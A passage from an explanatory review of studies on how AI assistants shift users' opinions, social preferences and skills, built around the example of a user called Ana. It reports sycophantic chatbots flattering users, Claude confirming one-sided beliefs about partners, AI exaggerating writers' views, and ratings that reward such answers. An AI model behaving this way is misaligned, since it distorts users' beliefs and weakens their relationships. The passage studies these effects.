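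It can also be reasonable to keep changing one's mind after a warning. If a friend says she is going to persuade you that the moon landings happened, her photographs and rock samples are just as good as evidence as if she had said nothing. This may explain why telling people about the AI's aim made little difference to its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The information probably didn't halve that effect, but the experiment could have missed a smaller reduction. When a policy is disputed, though, learning that a campaign chose all the arguments is a good reason to wonder what it left out.

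Specific corrections also worked better than general warnings. After an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told them that it had misled them, and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, so the correction left people more sceptical than they had been before the first conversation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people afterwards only that the suggestions had been biased, and this did not change people's opinions. The issues differed, and it is easier to refute a false claim than to correct a one-sided opinion about fracking, but it seems plausible that people needed the missing evidence more than the warning.

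### Agreeing to an influence one cannot detect

The warnings about biased autocomplete did not protect people, but they could still have helped someone decide whether to use the program. Patients can consent to a drug that causes drowsiness even though reading the label won't keep them awake. Similarly, Ana can agree to use an assistant that may influence her opinions.

The comparison is limited because a drowsy patient notices the effect and can decide not to drive, whereas Ana would think she had worked out a changed opinion for herself. Agreeing to the assistant would therefore mean accepting the risk that it would change some of her opinions, but it would not mean that she had agreed to hold the new ones or had good reasons for them.

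To judge that risk, she would need to know which way the assistant tends to push people and by roughly how much. She would learn neither from a notice that suggestions "may be biased". A company that deliberately promotes a position could publish its instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did. If the bias came unintentionally from training, the company would have no such instructions to publish and would have to measure the effect by experiment.

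Even an accurate notice might not help Ana recognise the influence on herself. The people who learned afterwards that their autocomplete had been biased kept their new opinions. They might appear to pass Christman's test, which is whether someone would disown a view after learning how they came to hold it. But if they thought the bias had affected only other people, they had not really considered how they formed their own opinions.

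Ana could protect herself better by writing down her own thoughts before she uses the assistant. Naaman told Science News that he does this before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. This makes sense if much of the influence of suggestions comes from their arriving before people have thought of anything. A company could make this easier by showing suggestions only when someone asks for them.

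Writing first would be only a partial safeguard, because Röttger and colleagues' participants wrote their own paragraphs before seeing the AI's, and most still preferred the AI's. Ana would have to keep her rough notes and compare them with the finished letter to check what was missing and whether she had meant to drop it. If her notes mentioned the bicycle and the letter didn't, she could put it back.

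Companies may have little reason to make such checks unnecessary. Röttger and colleagues found a way to cut the AI's exaggeration of people's opinions by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, partly, it seems, because the less extreme paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident. A company that judged its assistant by which drafts people chose would probably keep the version that exaggerated more, even though its users had said they did not want AI to do that.

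## Trials over several weeks: preferring AI to people

Suppose Ana has finished the letter to her grieving friend and feels low herself. She could ring her brother, or she could tell the assistant, which is already open on her screen. A change in whom she turns to on such evenings would matter more to her than a change in her opinion of fracking. Several recent trials, most of them lasting weeks, have measured changes in whom people turn to.

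### Getting the listener they had not chosen

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which a total of 1,951 people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. Most chose the AI: 76% in the first study, 70% in the second and 63% in the third. The other participant was a stranger, which probably led more people to choose the AI. Those who chose the AI expected a stranger to be about as supportive as the AI but much more judgemental, while those who chose the human expected far more support from a person and no more judgement.

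The first study stopped there. In the other two, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a partner for a five-minute text conversation, so only some got the partner they wanted. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Everyone knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the human listeners had the same instructions as the AI, to be supportive and empathetic.

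Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it enjoyed the conversation 1.1 points more on a seven-point scale than those who got a human, and were 1.2 points more satisfied on another. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI did not score reliably higher for empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue, but those who got it were half a point more satisfied. The paper's title is therefore right about three of the four measures. A language model that scored the transcripts rated the AI equally empathetic towards both groups, so the difference probably came from what people expected.

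After the conversation, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared both among people who had originally wanted the AI and among those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences or choices influence later ones. Two people who start with the same preference can end up with different ones because one of them happened to get the AI.

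Most of the movement in the groups' choices was toward people, though Shi and colleagues stress the danger of drifting away from them. We can work out what each group had chosen at the start from the published group sizes.

| Partner they got | People | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to the AI barely changed the overall share who chose it, while talking to a stranger lowered that share by about 17 percentage points. The two questions differed slightly, since the first was about the coming conversation and the second about some future experience. There was also no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so it is unclear how much answers would have changed without one. Still, people's reported beliefs fit this pattern. Those who talked to a stranger found the stranger 1.2 points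 less judgemental than they had feared, and those who talked to the AI found it 1.1 points more supportive than they had expected. Two-thirds of the AI group had already wanted the AI, so the share choosing it had less room to rise.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

People answered those questions minutes after a single chat, so their new preferences may not have lasted. Shi and colleagues' fourth study, which they ran with OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for talking about personal issues.

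| Daily topic | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

After adjusting for people's first answers, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high for people with personal topics as for those with non-personal topics, and a little over twice as high for people who could talk about anything. The overall shifts were small, with a Cohen's d of 0.12 in each direction. Even in the group that changed most, far more people still chose a human than chose AI.

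Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The movement away from people fits this conclusion, since only the personal group moved significantly further than the non-personal group. The movement towards AI fits less well, because the free-choice group's preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, even though under 10% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. A few personal conversations may be enough to cause the shift, or ordinary use may make people more willing to confide in a chatbot about other things.

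The evidence for a shift towards AI is also stronger than that for a shift away from people. The survey covered seven situations, including casual conversation and help with tasks, and the paper focuses on one of them. If we correct for testing all seven, the differences in choosing AI remain significant, but the difference in choosing a human doesn't.

The first-day figures also call for caution. Before anyone had talked to ChatGPT, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI for personal issues. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. The gap may exist because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the trial and met the researchers' conditions. People who disliked confiding in a machine had more reason to drop out if their topics were personal, and those who stayed may have been the most likely to come to like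 it. Adjusting for first-day answers removes only part of this problem.

People were more likely to choose AI at the end if, in their transcripts, ChatGPT often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy, and if they often shared problems with it. These behaviours might have caused the shift, but nobody randomised them, and someone who is coming to like confiding in ChatGPT will naturally share more problems and get more sympathy in return.

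### Why the same trial found no effect on loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same trial of 981 people, seems to contradict this result. Shi and colleagues refer readers to it for the other outcomes. In an updated version from October 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that the assigned topics and type of voice or text had no significant effect on loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who used ChatGPT more than the trial required had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

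Both results can be true because Shi and colleagues analysed whom people said they would choose, while Fang and colleagues analysed how people felt and what they did. Someone can say they would choose a chatbot and still spend time with the same friends.

A change in preference could also harm some people without showing up in a group average. In the personal group, the share choosing AI rose by about 12 percentage points. If those 12 people in every 100 became lonelier by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.06 standard deviations. With about 330 people per topic, the trial would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

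Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT every day, so comparing topics would not reveal whether daily use made all of them slightly lonelier. A French experiment included a control group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked the other half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with the control group, the AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group saw less of their friends and family, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

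This trial is the best evidence that confiding in AI daily can make people worse off, because it was large and had a control group. But it doesn't establish that the AI caused the harm, since the control group had no daily task and writing about one's troubles every evening might lower anyone's mood. Fréget told Fortune that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances. The participants also talked to an AI because researchers had asked them to, and people who seek it out may benefit more, as they did in Shi and colleagues' five-minute conversations.

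Smaller trials have had less worrying results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days of using a companion chatbot.

### Flattery and other people

Chatbots may change how people feel about their friends without changing how often they see them. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with its users whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Most discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with one of three versions of GPT-4o, and the rest had no AI. The flattering version supported whatever the person thought, the neutral one laid out several perspectives, and the challenging one pointed out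 flaws.

At the end of the trial, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version (*d* = 0.20). They spent just as much time with others. They were still less willing to ask the AI for personal advice than to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19).

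Ibrahim and colleagues think that the flattering AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in social satisfaction. But the researchers measured satisfaction and feeling understood at around the same time, so dissatisfaction with friends could equally have made the AI seem more understanding. They had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and they chose dilemmas in which the person was considering something unwise, where flattery would make the most difference. The effect was a fifth of a point and needs to be tested in another trial before anyone relies on it.

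A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how the change could begin. After one conversation with the flattering AI, people expected that a friend, relative or partner would take slightly more effort to understand them (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Ana might tell the assistant about a quarrel with her cousin and then not mention it when her brother rings, so he would have no chance to tell her that the cousin had a point.

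Giving people a choice of styles doesn't seem to prevent this. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk with all three versions, without labels, and asked which one they would like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected if all three were equally appealing. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. They had exchanged only a few messages with each version, so they could not have known how three weeks with the flattering one might affect their view of their friends.

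### What people tell a model that remembers them

In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of personalised models, closeness grew by about 0.15 points a session. People also described their conversations as increasingly intimate, whether the model had access to earlier conversations, a profile of them or no information about them.

In the transcripts, however, the number of times people revealed opinions, feelings, experiences or facts about themselves rose every day in all three groups, and rose about 60% faster for the model with memory. The researchers did not correct for the many other comparisons they made, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds, people tell a model with memory more about themselves without realising it. Asking Ana whether she is comfortable with how much she has shared would then be a poor check, because she might think she has shared less than she has.

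People also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with chatbots in general. Those whose model had memory or no personalisation became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose model had a profile stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that draws on a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so it is less likely to replace a person. But every group used an AI, so the trial can't show that AI caused the fall in comfort. Discussing difficult relationships for five days might make anyone hesitate to raise them with an acquaintance, even without AI.

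### Perhaps people have just learned that AI is useful

An innocent explanation for all of this is that many people have never confided in a chatbot and expect it to be useless or cold. When they try it, they find that it responds well to what they tell it, and they become more willing to use it again. Returning for that reason is no more a loss of self than going back to a new dentist they liked.

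Shi and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. People who had wanted a human but got the AI began with a lower opinion of AI's emotional support than people who had chosen AI. Within five minutes, their opinion rose to where the other group's had started. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to think the lower opinion was mistaken. According to Sasin's summary of the same title, participants expected little benefit from a companion chatbot, but it eased their loneliness about as much as talking to a person did.

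People can learn from a pleasant conversation how they feel during it and straight afterwards, but not how they will feel after a month of such conversations. The French participants who enjoyed theirs became lonelier. Ana could be right that the assistant is kind at midnight and still be wrong about how talking to it will affect her over a year.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to separating usefulness from other reasons for coming back to an AI. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of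 the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

People did not find the warmer versions more helpful. The difference was 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. At first, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet they were on average 6 points sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, and using these versions made them more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

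The warmer versions made people want more AI companionship than equally helpful colder ones did, so people weren't only learning how useful the AI was. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. That comparison may be too strong. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, and it's normal to feel a little sad when something pleasant ends. The warmer versions also remained more engaging than the colder ones, so people still had a reason to prefer them.

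Kirk and colleagues' participants also felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, whereas closeness rose throughout the five days of Akbulut and colleagues' study. Different models and questions may explain the difference, or an early sense of closeness may wear off. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants' sense that the AI understood them was still rising slightly after three weeks.

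Stated preferences may not change behaviour much, either. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that in a two-week trial with students, only those who texted another student every day became less lonely, although the chatbot expressed more empathy. Students who had texted a person were also more likely to continue after the trial than those who had used the chatbot or kept a journal. If trying a chatbot always led people to use it more, we would expect more of the chatbot group to have continued.

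None of these trials shows that a preference for AI reinforces itself until people no longer need each other. For that to happen, each conversation with AI would have to make the next more likely, and the effect would have to last. Shi and colleagues asked about preferences only on the first and last days, so the shift could have finished in the first week or still have been growing at the end. They also didn't track whom people actually turned to.

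### Agreeing to an experience nobody chose

People can come to prefer AI without setting out to. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of an online community of people with AI companions, which suggests that many of them came across emotional support from AI by chance, while using ChatGPT or a similar assistant for something else.

Suppose Ana does ring her brother that evening, and he doesn't answer. She goes back to the letter and types that she is too tired to finish it, and the assistant asks whether she is all right. They talk for ten minutes, which helps, and the next time she feels low she thinks of the assistant first.

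This is harder to judge than a choice whose result Ana could not foresee, because she never made a choice in favour of the assistant. She only decided to ring her brother. If she had refused in advance to confide in an AI, the refusal would have protected her only as long as she avoided the experience that changed her mind. Her later approval can't settle the matter, because that same experience produced it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make a similar point about companies that treat repeated use as proof of what people want. Someone who keeps returning may be following a preference they already had, one that earlier use gave them, or both.

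Ana's new preference would also pass most of the philosophical tests. Nobody hid anything from her, so learning how she came to prefer the assistant would probably not make her disown the preference. The influence did not bypass her judgement either, because she fairly judged the conversation to be a good one. Elster's worry about people adjusting their preferences to what they can get applies a little better, since the assistant was available and her brother was not. But she found talking to the assistant better than she had expected, and did not come to think less of talking to her brother.

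It would be absurd to require consent before every experience that might change a preference. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study changed their choices more after talking to a stranger than after talking to an AI, and nobody should need a consent form to talk to a stranger. Keeping Ana away from the assistant to preserve her old preference would also prevent her from correcting it if it was mistaken.

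Unlike the stranger at the bus stop, the assistant is there every evening, so Ana can correct some mistakes more easily than others. If she wrongly decides that the assistant is a poor listener, she will probably find out, because it will still be open on her screen the next day. But once she wrongly decides that her brother is too busy to be bothered, she stops ringing him and gets no more evidence. Her preference could then last because she has stopped testing it, even if two or three phone calls would change her mind.

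Shi and colleagues propose that an assistant that detects an emotional conversation should encourage the user to contact people as well. They have not tested this, and users could get used to ignoring a line about reaching out to loved ones. Ana's assistant would be more useful if it suggested trying her brother again tomorrow, and asked her after a month whether she wants to keep confiding in it. It could show her how often she had confided in it and tell her about the French results. She could answer better if she had also phoned her brother a few times that month, because otherwise she would be comparing the assistant with her memory of him.

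## Records of real use and surveys of users

Ana, like most users, started using AI for her own reasons, unlike the participants in those trials. Researchers study this kind of use by reading records of real conversations, observing people at work and running surveys. These methods are closer to ordinary life than a trial, but they usually lack a comparison group, so it is harder to tell what the AI caused.

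### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers wanted to know how often an assistant leaves people less in charge of their own situation, which they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

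Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is worthless scrub when endangered species live there. It might subtly pressure them into putting economic needs first, against their own values, without distorting the facts. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest, but lack time and ask the assistant to write their public comment. The comment might then fail to express their position. Ana's letters would fit this last case if they conveyed less care than she felt.

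Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if people needed the skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered if they have GPS, because they can still get where they want to go. By this standard, losing her ability to spell would not disempower Ana, but losing her ability to notice when a friend needs comfort would.

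Deferring to others disempowers people only if it leads them to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that are not true to their values. Children rightly defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which the other person has authority over them. Ana might sensibly take the assistant's advice when writing to a family whose mourning customs she doesn't know.

These exclusions are reasonable, since otherwise every driver who uses a satnav would count as disempowered. But they mean that people could lose a lot of skill while the rate of disempowerment stayed low. The definition also compares people's judgments and actions with their values, without settling which values are authentic when those values change. This second gap matters more for Ana. If she has stopped believing that a condolence letter should take effort, an effortless letter fits her present values and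 conflicts only with her old ones.

### How the researchers classified conversations

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript. They compare this potential to that of a visit to a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes what patients believe about their own health. The doctor could use that position to do harm, but a good doctor uses it in the patient's interest. The researchers counted a harm as actual only if the same conversation contained some sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

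AI models did nearly all the reading, partly to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation's potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the scale for actions, asking "should I send this now?" about something minor was mild, regularly handing over significant decisions was moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life was severe. Finally, models grouped similar conversations and summarized each group.

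| Kind of disempowerment | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Inauthentic value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions at odds with values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The researchers looked for harm in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for it, so dividing one column by the other would not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm. Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About one conversation in 300 came from someone who seemed severely vulnerable, for example because they were in an acute crisis.

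The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture, and below 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Ana's letters fall under relationships and lifestyle, the riskiest category, although most conversations in it raised no such concern.

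When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually did so by enthusiastically agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. These cases were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. On moral questions, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude sometimes called their partner toxic or a narcissist after hearing only one side. Where the risk concerned users' actions, Claude most often wrote complete messages for them to send, usually to someone close to them. In one group of conversations about romance, it told users how many hours to wait before replying.

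### "It wasn't me"

Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, former partners or relatives, and then came back to say they regretted it. A summary of about 50 such cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A model wrote the summary, and its quotations are illustrative and may not be the users' exact words.

These people seem to have disowned their messages, which is the reaction Christman's test is meant to detect. But many of the messages had also ended in a quarrel, a rejection or a blocked number. If the reply had been affectionate, the same person might have felt that Claude had put their feelings perfectly. Regret may depend as much on how a message turned out as on whether it was true to the sender. Ana's friends thank her for her letters, so she would have little reason for regret, whatever the letters left out.

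Most of those who had acted on a distorted belief did not regret it. They had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and they still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they would have said they were glad if asked. Sharma and colleagues found no inauthentic value judgements, but that is also weak reassurance. They point out that people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later, when they are unlikely to return to the same chat to report it.

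### High ratings and a rising trend

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across subjects. The share was also above average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values.

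People tend to like these conversations unless they come to regret them. This doesn't prove they prefer being disempowered, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. But it is a warning to any company that trains its assistant on ratings. It also makes Carroll and colleagues' hypothetical Bob, who came to love what he had once disliked, seem less far-fetched.

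The researchers also tested a preference model, software that scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They gave Claude 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 attempts at each. Selecting answers this way did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. Training on the preference model's scores would therefore probably neither create nor remove the problem.

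The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Users may also have complained less about bad code as models made fewer basic mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. But the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects can't fully explain the rise either. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 and fell again towards the end of the year.

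### How far to trust the figures

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier, Opus, against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare conversations about relationships with conversations about software, but not to count rare events. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 conversations. Opus read 110,233 conversations, and if it wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, about 1,100 cases would be false. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule out an error rate of 1%.

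Some errors were obvious. Several users counted as treating Claude as their master had actually made Claude call *them* master. Other errors would make the figures too low. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. People who regretted a message may also have told a friend instead of Claude.

Anthropic has an interest in low figures for its own product, and outsiders can't check them because only the company has the transcripts. Still, it published an unfavorable result, a rising trend that coincided with its own releases, and the researchers released their prompts so that others can use them on different assistants. The grading could also be biased in a subtler way, because one Claude model graded others. If Opus rates a certain amount of flattery as normal, it will miss that amount in other Claude models.

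The biggest limitation for studying gradual change is that the researchers analysed each conversation separately. Suppose Ana starts a new chat for every letter. She asks for a better phrase in one and a draft in another, and a reader of any single chat would see a woman getting help with a letter. By step five there might be even less to notice, because the assistant acts without her having to ask what to say. The method is much better at detecting someone who hands over their judgement dramatically in one long conversation than someone who does it over two years. Sharma and colleagues recommend that future studies follow people across conversations and interview them.

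### Doctors who work without their AI again

Unlike Ana's friends, workplaces keep records of performance from before AI arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without AI in the three months after.

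*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before exposure to AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is probably not just chance. HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI still predicted a lower detection rate in an analysis that included patients' age and sex.

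The main objection is that nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. According to the review, different patients, the season or an existing trend could explain the fall. This is a serious problem when comparing two three-month periods, particularly because the doctors now used AI for only some procedures. The patients they examined without it may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The Decoder adds that the study covered only one AI system and highly experienced doctors.

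A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

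| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, then returned to about their starting level. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results a reassuring signal.

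The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial can't exclude a moderate loss. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. They did about a thousand procedures in total after the AI was removed, so a skill that dipped for a few weeks and then recovered would barely affect the average. For now, the Polish result justifies continuing to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI makes them worse.

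If the loss is real, even Sharma and colleagues would count it as deskilling, because doctors would be less able to protect their patients when the system is down.

### Cancer specialists who noticed a change

Detection rates don't measure what doctors think is happening to them. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026). They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. By the hospital's own measures, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better.

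Within months, some of the staff had misgivings. A senior doctor who had once sensed immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan now did so less often, and said, "My intuition is rusting." One planner used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, but often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven planners in the study said they had become slower at working without the AI. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch, they took longer than they used to.

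The change also affected how people saw themselves. Early on they called the system a teammate or an assistant, but later some feared becoming "button-pushers" or "AI babysitters". They had agreed to faster planning, and found that the change was also altering what it meant to be good at their jobs. This is one of the few studies in which people describe identity drift as it happens.

The study is weak evidence that skills declined. It had no control group, and the staff mostly judged their own abilities. Many already saw AI as a threat to their profession, and months of workshops about its effects could have encouraged them to see any bad day as a sign that their skills had declined. The informal test was too small to show whether they had.

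It is better evidence that people can notice gradual change early enough to respond. One member of staff made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before seeing it, with a coffee for the closest guess. Unlike Ana, these specialists had trained for years, could remember working without the system and had colleagues to compare notes with. Ehsan and colleagues worry more about newer staff, who may never develop the judgement that their seniors fear losing, and so would have no loss to notice.

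### What people say they would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, across nine areas of life, and each person considered one task from each area. People were more willing to hand over tasks in communication and travel than in mental health, physical health and professional work. They were also less willing to hand over a task if they thought automating it would make it less fulfilling. Worries about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

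The researchers illustrate the boundary with an invented woman called Maya. She is happy for an agent to answer her landlord and rebook a flight, but hesitates when it offers to turn her therapy journal notes into a full entry. Communication includes letters to friends as well as to landlords, and in the Claude conversations people most often risked acting against their own values in personal relationships. A general willingness to delegate communication could therefore hide the distinction that matters most to Ana.

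People who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it. This would fit Ana's story, in which each step made the next seem natural. But people may also have tried AI first on the tasks they never wanted to do, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

In their written answers, many participants said that AI could do much of the work as long as they stayed involved or had the final say. Ana stays within that limit even at step five, where she still approves every letter. But having the final say protects people only if they use it, and the workers in Epoch AI's survey seldom changed much. People may also overestimate how much they direct the work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of real conversations in which the model made 11% to 26% of the contributions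 that shaped a task's goals, more than users realised.

### Who struggles to control their use

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults a year after they had taken part in a five-week experiment. They define problematic use as use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. Such use was uncommon, with an average score of 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and only seven people above the midpoint.

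People who had reported stronger motives for using AI a year earlier, whether for company, escape, fun or practical help, scored higher for problematic use. Whether they now used AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for about three times as much of this link as how often they used it. This held even for people whose original motives were practical, as Ana's were.

But the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The two measures also overlap, because the scale for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The researchers also didn't measure problematic use at the start, so nobody knows whether it had increased. The low average may understate problematic use, because those who didn't return for the follow-up were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported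 a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who did return.

The follow-up also provides rare evidence on whether effects last. In the original experiment, some participants used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for five weeks while others carried on as normal. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in loneliness, dependence or attitudes to AI. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, they would usually have missed any difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, and most of the effects in the trials that lasted several weeks were smaller than that.

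Even a perfect measure of problematic use would probably miss Ana, because she doesn't hide her use, lose sleep over it, or try and fail to stop.

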